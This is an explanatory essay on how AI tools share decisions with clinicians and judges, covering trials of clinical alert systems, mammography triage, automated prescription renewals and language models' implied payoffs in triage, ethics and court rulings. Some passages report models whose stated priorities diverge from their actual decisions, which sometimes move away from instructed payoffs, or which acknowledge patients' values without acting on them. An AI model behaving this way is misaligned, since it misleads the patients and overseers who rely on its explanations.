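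In the later trial, however, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 20% of the alerts fully, 57% partly and 23% not at all. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28% of cases. They faulted 716 responses in total, so they must have objected to more than refusals. Even if they faulted all 232 refusals and all 195 cases of full compliance, the remaining 289 were partial responses, out of 573. The experts hadn't met the patients, and clinicians may have had good reasons for some of the responses the experts faulted. But the experts rated only 4% of the advice unsafe or inappropriate, so clinicians had few chances to improve on it by refusing.

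### Fewer errors without healthier patients

A large fall in errors can leave health almost unchanged if most patients would have recovered anyway. Treatment failed for 20 in every 1,000 patients whose clinicians didn't have the tool, so even a perfect tool could have prevented at most 20 failures per 1,000. Six patients in the trial died, and Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

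Such an average can hide a large benefit to a single patient. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer who heard an unusual sound in a baby's heart and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The officer credits the tool and says she would otherwise have sent him home. If she is right, he benefited enormously, but one such case among thousands of patients with coughs and fevers would barely change the treatment failure rate.

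The count of errors has weaknesses too. In the earlier study, 108 physicians rated a sample of visits from the written records alone. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, and raters couldn't tell whether an examination missing from the notes had been skipped or just not recorded. Pairs of raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The later trial also found better diagnoses and plans in the written records, but no clear improvement in treatment for the specific conditions it checked, such as high blood pressure and malnutrition in children.

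Patients' reports are no better as a measure. Korom and colleagues found that 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines later sought care elsewhere, compared with 7.9% of those given at least one inappropriate medicine. Patients who want antibiotics for a cold may be happier with a clinician who wrongly prescribes them.

The tool probably reduced errors, and any effect on short-term health was small. In the trial, the model cost about four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

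### Breast screening in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in a screening programme like Sweden's. In the MASAI trial, an AI scored each mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the image, according to Lund University. The AI never cleared a woman by itself, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

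Earlier analyses of AI-supported mammography found 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers detected, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). If every scan is read either once or twice, a 44% cut means that about 88% of scans were read only once.

Some of the extra cancers found by screening might never have caused trouble, so finding more doesn't prove that fewer women were harmed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks at interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. A programme that misses more cancers should have more interval cancers.

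HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, among 105,934 women. The ecancer report of the trial describes this as a 12% reduction, but the difference is roughly 82 women against 93 and could easily be due to chance. The trial tested whether the AI-supported programme was no worse than standard reading, and the programme met that criterion. According to epocrates, the programme also detected a significantly larger share of cancers than the 73.8% that standard reading found, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

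The trial tested the risk scores and the marks on the images together, so it can't show how much each contributed. A second radiologist may have added little for low-risk women even without AI, or the marks may have made up for her absence.

### When dividing cases beats sharing them

AI Consult comments on every patient, whereas MASAI's AI determines which scans get more human attention. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) treat the choice between such arrangements as a design problem. They approach it through "sufficient statistics", an economics method for choosing a policy from a few measured quantities instead of a full theory of how people think. A hospital could apply the idea by counting, at each level of the AI's score, the errors made by the AI alone, by a doctor alone and by a doctor who can see the score. The example below uses invented numbers and counts all errors as equally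 bad.

| AI's score | Scans | Errors by AI alone | Errors by doctor alone | Errors by doctor who sees the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 600 | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| Middling | 300 | 75 | 36 | 45 |
| High | 100 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Total | 1,000 | 86 | 62 | 63 |

The AI makes the most errors overall, and showing the doctor its scores doesn't help her on average. But if the AI decides the scans with low and high scores and the doctor reads the rest without seeing their scores, total errors fall to 6 + 36 + 5 = 47, and she reads only 300 scans.

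Showing the doctor the AI's score works better than dividing the scans between them wherever she uses the score well enough. If training cut her errors on the middling scans from 45 to 30, the hospital should show her the score for those scans, and total errors would fall to 41. It should still leave the low-scoring scans to the AI unless her errors on them fell below six. A similar division suited the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' X-ray experiment.

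A hospital can't safely decide how to divide work between doctors and AI without such records. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers fixed rules that combine two probabilities, such as a doctor's and an AI's, into one decision. Both sources are calibrated, so 80% of the patients they give an 80% chance of disease have it. According to the theorem, any rule that doesn't in effect always follow the same source can do worse than either source alone.

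Following whichever of the clinician and the AI is more confident, meaning the one whose estimate is further from 50%, can fail even though it looks sensible. The following example with 150 invented patients shows how.

| Patients | Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate | How many are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80% | 80% | 80 |
| 20 | 80% | 40% | 0 |
| 20 | 40% | 80% | 0 |
| 30 | 40% | 40% | 20 |

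The doctor's estimates are accurate as probabilities: 80 of the 100 patients she puts at 80% are ill, as are 20 of the 50 she puts at 40%. The same is true of the AI's estimates. If each calls a patient ill when the estimate is above 50%, each gets 110 of the 150 patients right. Following whichever is more confident gets only 90 right, because in this group the more confident one is wrong whenever they disagree. Calling patients ill only when both estimates are above 50% would get 130 right, but nobody could know this without comparing past estimates with what happened.

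The paper suggests that collaboration can work if one party's only job is to identify "obvious" cases, but warns that high confidence alone doesn't make a case obvious. A fact like Meehl's broken leg would make a case obvious, but a doctor's strong feeling about an X-ray usually wouldn't.

In MASAI, if the AI wrongly gave a woman a low score and the single radiologist missed her cancer, the tumour would often become apparent within two years and count against the programme. In many other systems that divide work between AI and clinicians, such mistakes stay hidden, so a hospital would need to send some low-scoring cases to doctors at random to check that the AI was right to score them low.

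### Prescription renewals in Utah

In Utah, the company Doctronic is testing an AI that would eventually renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The software asks patients about their health, then recommends a renewal or refers them to a doctor. It covers about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and it can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

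After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a licensed practitioner has to authorise every request, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The company would check 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes the early safeguard as a review of the first 250 patients.

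Results from the first five months show how often Doctronic's own physicians agreed with the software. The table applies those rates to 1,000 requests.

| The AI's decision | Requests | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | 655 | 65 (wanted more information) |
| Refer to a doctor | 280 | 193 | 87 (thought the AI overly cautious) |

A second physician reviewed the cases where the first wanted more information, and usually approved the renewal. Neither physician approved about 22 of the 720 renewals. So the physicians' disagreements would more often have loosened the AI's decisions than tightened them. The sample was small and the company employs the reviewers, though the state has started an independent review.

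Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz says the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would change the threshold for approval, which depends on how bad it is for a patient to run out of a drug compared with continuing one that has become dangerous. In the first phase a physician can reject the result case by case, but by the third phase whoever tunes the system will be judging how those two harms compare for nearly every patient.

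Doctors have objected to treating renewals as routine. One told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he often finds a patient's condition has changed after six months, and that blood thinners on the list become dangerous if someone develops a stomach ulcer. The company relies on its questions to bring out such facts. Several drugs have since been removed from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats. The state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it was live, and in April 2026 called for its immediate suspension.

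Utah lets its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy relax state rules for approved companies for one to three years. The office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents in roughly the first three months, but no robust evidence of benefits yet. The FDA had not ruled on the system as of January, according to MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, and a former FDA lawyer suggests that renewals might count as the practice of medicine. The FDA's exemption for decision support would fit the later phases poorly, because it assumes that a professional reviews the software's suggestions.

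Responsibility for mistakes is also unsettled. Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for harm, notes Mello, whose analysis is covered in *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. While a physician signs every renewal, a patient at least has a doctor to hold responsible, but most patients would not have one in the third phase.

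### Whether doctors lose skill

All these arrangements rely on clinicians who can still do the work themselves, whether to catch the AI's mistakes or to take the cases it hands over. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines whether working with AI erodes that ability.

Researchers studied 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen, and switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done on days it was off in the three months after. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

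| | Examinations | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The six-point fall between the top two rows was statistically significant, and it persisted after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. If so, they would be losing attention more than skill, and the decline might be easier to reverse.

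But the patients may have changed. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations almost doubled. If the extra patients were less likely to have adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen without any change in the doctors. Even examinations with AI found adenomas less often than doctors had before AI was introduced. A healthier group of patients would explain this, but so would a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for. The doctors might also have hurried because they were busier, and the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking.

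There are other reasons to be cautious about this finding. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, and some of the fall may be a return to normal after an unusually good period. Experts quoted by The Decoder wanted more rigorous studies, noting that this one covered only one AI system and very experienced doctors. They still recommended regular practice without AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about another colonoscopy study, calls that study's results "a reassuring signal".

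If the loss is real, whether the software improves detection overall depends on how often it is used. Pooled trials found that AI raised detection by 8.1 points. If detection fell by six points whenever the software was off, a hospital would have to use it in more than 43% of examinations to see a net gain. But Budzyń and colleagues point out that the doctors in those trials may already have been doing worse than usual on the days without AI. If they had lost the full six points, the true gain from AI would be only 2.1 points, and the hospital would have to use it in at least 74% of examinations.

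Penda's clinicians seem to have moved in the opposite direction. Among those who could see AI Consult's alerts, the share of visits where the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% among those who couldn't. They may have learned to avoid the mistakes, though part of the fall may have come from learning to write notes that didn't trigger a red response. The order of work may matter, because AI Consult gives feedback after the clinician has written down her own view, so she finds out what she missed, whereas the colonoscopy software marks a polyp while the doctor is still looking.

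## Whether language models can supply the judgement too

The division of labour between machines and people assumes that only people can work out payoffs. Researchers can test that assumption with a large language model, but not with a risk score. If someone describes a patient and asks what to do, the model typically recommends an action and gives some reasons. That advice implies a set of payoffs, even if neither the developer nor the user has stated any.

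### Finding the payoffs behind the advice

The threshold rule lets a researcher work backwards from advice to payoffs. Suppose a man with chest pain asks a model whether to go to the emergency department. The researcher sends many copies of his message, identical except for one line that states his chance of a heart attack. The model tells him to stay at home when the chance is 8% or less and to go when it is 10% or more, so its threshold $t$ is somewhere between the two. Rearranging the threshold formula gives

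$$\frac{c_{FN}}{c_{FP}} = \frac{1-t}{t}$$

which is 11.5 at a threshold of 8% and 9 at a threshold of 10%. The model therefore behaves as though missing a heart attack is between 9 and 11.5 times as bad as a needless trip. If a second model changes its advice between 30% and 35%, it behaves as though a missed heart attack is only about twice as bad. A man with a 20% risk would get opposite advice from the two models, although they agree about his risk.

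Contract law offers an example in which the arithmetic is easy to check. Sometimes a business can break a contract, compensate the other side in full and still profit from a better offer. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment that collected 158,388 pieces of advice on such choices from five models, including the three 2025 models below.

| Model | Advised breaking the contract | Change when told to act as the client's lawyer |
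|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 21.0 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.9% | 24.4 points higher |

Every model correctly calculated that breaking the contract became profitable at about $2,001, so their advice probably differed because their answers gave different weight to keeping a promise. Rizner works for a company that sells legal software, but the result doesn't obviously promote the company, since it implies that a law firm choosing a model is also choosing a view of contracts.

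Most patients can't state their own risk, so Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, asked models for the probability that a patient needed emergency care in one conversation and for a decision in another. They looked for the threshold that best explained each model's decisions across 1,248 versions of cases written by clinicians. They tested GPT-5-mini, from August 2025, and five models from 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5. A single threshold generally accounted for 80% to 100% of a model's decisions. This method could help to separate poor predictions from a low threshold, which the Llama 3 bail comparison in Dane County couldn't do.

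When given no instructions on how to weigh the two kinds of error, the models favoured avoiding missed emergencies over avoiding false alarms, with strengths ranging from moderate to strong. The weighting depended on the model and on how much it reasoned before answering. A hospital that switched to a cheaper setting could therefore unintentionally change the threshold for every patient.

The study followed up an earlier test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI released in early 2026. In that test, the service sent only 48% of clear emergencies to hospital, along with about 10% of the cases that weren't emergencies. The models that Yamin and colleagues compared with it sent between 94% and 100% of emergencies, but also between 12% and 28% of the other cases.

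The test had 64 emergencies and 512 other cases, so ChatGPT Health missed about 33 emergencies and made about 51 needless referrals. A model at the worst end of both ranges would miss about four emergencies and make about 143 needless referrals. Anyone who thinks a missed emergency is more than about three times as bad as a needless referral should still prefer that model.

Payoffs don't explain the whole gap. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind the service, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral, the share of emergencies caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless referrals. Lowering the threshold for referral would normally increase both correct and needless referrals, so the service may not have been applying a consistent threshold. The researchers couldn't check this because that version of the service is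 no longer available.

### Giving a model the payoffs

A hospital that dislikes a model's default could state its own ratio in the instructions. In the triage experiment, GPT-5.4 followed stated ratios closely even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the two DeepSeek models hardly adjusted unless they reasoned first. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction but less than the instructions required, especially when the ratio was extreme.

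A model's stated payoffs are a poor guide to its decisions. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four diagnostic tasks to DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and two settings of GPT-5, all from 2025. The models could diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer the decision. The payoffs they stated in general terms matched between 24% and 58% of their decisions, while payoffs inferred from the decisions matched between 61% and 82%. The models tended to exaggerate how much worse a missed disease was than a false alarm. When the researchers told them which payoffs to use, they usually moved towards the target, but in a minority of cases they moved away from it.

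That study also found that adding a probability to the description of a case changed the payoffs implied by the models' decisions, mainly because models that had often deferred now made a choice. A threshold found by stating the risk, as in the chest pain example, may therefore not apply to a patient who describes only his symptoms. A hospital would do better to test the model on the kind of message it will receive.

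It would also help if models detected when they had not been told how harmful each kind of error would be. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, a 2026 paper, includes instructions that require a model to identify any missing figure for these harms before it decides. In one example, the harm of a false positive is set at 20 and that of a false negative at 80, and the model should choose an action only once it has both figures. A triage service built this way could ask the patient or the hospital for their priorities instead of applying a default without telling them.

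### Clinical choices that turn on values

A single ratio can describe a choice between two errors, but many medical decisions involve values that are harder to put on one scale. A psychiatrist deciding whether to hold a patient against his will has to weigh the patient's safety against his freedom. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 dilemmas of this kind, each with two medically reasonable options, and put them to 12 models and 25 American physicians. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from late 2025.

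The physicians often disagreed. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option had the support of more than 70% of them. Each model, by contrast, rarely changed its answer. When the researchers asked the same question ten times, the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times in 82% of cases.

This consistency held when the wording changed. In three models, rewording the sentences relevant to values changed fewer than 9% of decisions, compared with 3% when the researchers repeated the same question. Reversing the values in those sentences changed 23% of decisions. The models therefore responded more to what the patient wanted than to how the case was phrased, though most reversals did not change the advice.

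The researchers used each model's choices to estimate how much weight it gave to four principles of medical ethics: respecting the patient's wishes, doing good, avoiding harm and being fair to others. The physicians as a group gave 43.7% of the weight to the patient's wishes, while GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro gave them between 6.1% and 12.8%. The other eight models fell within the range of individual physicians.

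These percentages depend on how each option was labelled with the principle it serves, and physicians disagreed about many of the labels. When other physicians relabelled the cases, only six of the 12 models kept the same top principle, although mostly the same models were still furthest from the physicians. The physicians were volunteers, mainly from academic hospitals, so they may not represent physicians in general, let alone patients.

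A model that resembles a reasonable doctor can still have a very different effect. Suppose 55% of doctors would hold patients of a particular kind and 45% would let them go. Some of these patients would see a doctor who agreed with them, and others could ask for a second opinion. If every hospital used the same model, all of them would get the same advice.

A model might avoid this problem by adapting to what each patient says they want. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested four models from 2025 by adding patient statements, such as a preference for quality of life over length of life. Each model rated its recommendation from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive).

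| Model | Average rating with no preference stated | Average shift after a preference | Shifts in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 62.5% |

All four models acknowledged the patient's values every time, so a doctor would not have known from the explanation that those values had barely changed the recommendation. Requiring GPT-5.2 to list the values first made its recommendations slightly less responsive to them. But this was a pilot with two patients, one run for each condition, and no human comparison or test of different wordings. A small change may also be correct, since a patient's preferences shouldn't affect the advice much if his risk is far above any reasonable threshold.

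A model's recommendation can also depend on who the prompt says is making the decision. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, a 2026 study, found that models favoured the patient's autonomy when the patient was deciding, the patient's welfare when a clinician was deciding, and fairness to everyone when a committee was deciding. People often divide responsibility in the same way, so this isn't necessarily a mistake. But a hospital could get a different recommendation for the same patient by changing one line of its instructions, and might not realise that it had also changed which values the model favoured.

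### Models as judges

Judges' payoffs are harder to infer from an experiment, because the law limits what judges may consider. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges. The case was a simulated appeal in a war crimes trial. Its versions differed in whether they portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent.

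GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, followed precedent and was unaffected by sympathy. Law students in the same experiment behaved the same way, while the federal judges did the opposite. The model's pattern did not change when the researchers asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, or when they told it to consider sympathy. Posner and Saran (2025) report that the model would mention the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant. Their account, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, is a summary that Claude drafted and the researchers lightly edited.

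The summary treats the resemblance to students as a weakness because it assumes that experienced judges are better at judging. They may be better overall, but that doesn't make every way they differ from students an improvement. Sympathy could be a value that judges properly apply or an error that distracts them from the legal question, and the experiment can't show which. A model that always follows precedent also doesn't supply its own payoffs, but applies whatever weighing of outcomes earlier judges built into the rule.

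Posner described further experiments in an April 2026 lecture, covered in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. In one, human judges and AI models had to work out which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes about the facts or the law, while the models applied the rules consistently and without error. This is a strong result for tasks where the law determines the answer, but it is little evidence of how the models would handle bail or sentencing, where a judge has to weigh harms and no rule settles the answer.

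Other experiments have found models less detached. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five models from 2025 for two human biases. The models showed a weaker halo effect than people do, meaning that one good quality did less to improve their ratings of someone's other qualities, but they were more likely to rate victims as morally better than non-victims. Results varied between models and between runs of the same model, so the consistency in Posner's experiments may not extend to every legal question.

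*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, a September 2026 study, gave 20 models juror profiles and had them act as jurors in controversial American criminal cases. The models' early impressions persisted, emotional statements by defendants could help or hurt them, and ideology or affinity with the defendant affected verdicts. Some of this bias came from the assigned roles, which a court that wanted a neutral opinion wouldn't use. The roles may partly explain why these findings look like the opposite of the war crimes result.

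Models may also lack the necessary legal skill, apart from any question of values. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, a 2025 study, gave models the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. Factual correctness averaged 72%, but the accuracy of legal reasoning was below 40%. The most advanced models, notably GPT-4.1 from April 2025, wrote rulings that non-experts could mistake for professional work. Newer models may well reason better, so the reasoning score is a poor guide to what a court could buy today. The risk from polished writing is more likely to persist, because a judge short of time may take fluency as a sign of quality.

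### Draft orders in California

Courts have begun testing language models to draft documents that judges use. CalMatters, a news organisation, reports that the Los Angeles County Superior Court began a pilot in February 2026 with a tool from the company Learned Hand. The tool combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and can write research memos and draft orders. In Riverside County, the court's staff lawyers use it mainly to draft memos in civil and probate cases.

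Judges have so far used the tool mainly for civil cases, but the Los Angeles contract, worth about $314,000, includes plans to test it in criminal, family and probate divisions. The criminal uses it permits include motions to exclude evidence from a trial and requests from convicted people to reconsider their cases. The contract allows tests on live cases, but the court says that it tests the tool only on motions that judges have already decided and is months or years from putting it into use.

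A draft order goes further than a memo summarising the law, because it recommends a decision and supplies the reasons instead of leaving the judge to weigh the outcomes. Two judges at a Los Angeles luncheon suggested that the tool could one day produce tentative decisions on claims of racial bias in convictions and sentences. Another judge there feared that courts would "get stuck to that initial analysis". The company and the court deny any plan to use the tool this way.

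The fear seems reasonable, because a recommendation in Kentucky changed bail decisions without giving judges new information. A draft order could influence judges more, because a judge who disagrees with it also has to write her own reasons. Learned Hand's founder, Shlomo Klapper, doesn't claim that the tool is free of bias. He argues that its advantage over people is that anyone can test it, but the company hasn't yet published its own results.

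California's Judicial Council requires courts to adopt a policy before they use generative AI. The policies in Los Angeles and Riverside require disclosure only when AI has written a whole document. If a judge changes a few sentences of an order drafted by AI, the defendant may never learn that AI wrote the rest.

In July 2025, the High Court of Kerala, in India, set a stricter rule, barring judges in the state's district courts from using AI tools to arrive at any finding, relief, order or judgment. The Fifth Circuit, an American federal appeals court, has taken a similar view in general terms. Judge Edith Jones, quoting a US senator, wrote that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment" (Legal Tech Monitor, 2026).

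A ban on letting AI decide cases is harder to enforce when a judge reads an AI-written draft, agrees with it and signs than when a court hands over the whole case. Legally, the judge has made the decision, but the signed order doesn't show whether she would have weighed the outcomes the same way by herself. A court could test this by having judges decide a random sample of motions before they see the draft, and comparing the results with the rest.

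### Even treatment and the authority to decide

The main argument for letting models supply judgement is that they could treat people more consistently. Judges' thresholds differ, so a defendant's freedom can depend on which judge hears the case. A legislature could instead choose a ratio of harms, and a model could apply it to everyone. Researchers could test the model on thousands of invented cases before it was used on real defendants, which they can't do with a judge. The triage experiment suggests that some models can already follow such a ratio fairly closely.

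Models may also be able to estimate values that nobody has written down. *The Generative Reasonable Person*, a 2025 article, examines whether models can approximate what people consider reasonable in matters such as negligence and consent. If they can, a court might learn more about the public's standards from a model than from one judge's impression.

In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen reject the related claim that using models to interpret legal texts makes judges more objective. The contract experiment supports their doubts. A court that consulted GPT-5 and one that consulted Claude Opus 4.1 would have received nearly opposite advice, and someone would have had to choose which model to consult. Each court's decisions might be consistent, but they would reflect the values of the model it used.

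Better models wouldn't overcome the objection from authority. Suppose a model could state exactly how the average resident of a county would weigh a wrongful detention against a missed offence. That would give a judge excellent evidence of public opinion, but like a perfect poll, it couldn't make law as legislators can. Voters can remove legislators, and a defendant can appeal against a judge's ruling. Posner makes a similar point about close cases, saying "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

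Legislators could meet much of this objection by setting the ratio themselves and answering for it. The model would then apply their judgement, as the grids for PSA scores already apply a committee's. But a language model's main advantage over a grid is that it can take account of facts nobody listed in advance, such as a defendant's sick parent or a frightened neighbour. The legislature's ratio would not cover those facts, so the model would have to weigh the parent's care without guidance from anyone with authority.

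Medicine is different because the patient can supply that authority. A model could ask the watchmaker how he weighs numb fingers against a recurrence of cancer, work out his threshold for chemotherapy, and show him the calculation so that he could correct it if it didn't match what he cared about. A model that drew out his values accurately could serve him better than a doctor who applied her own threshold. But Basu's pilot gives little reason to assume that a model will act on his answers just because it repeats them.
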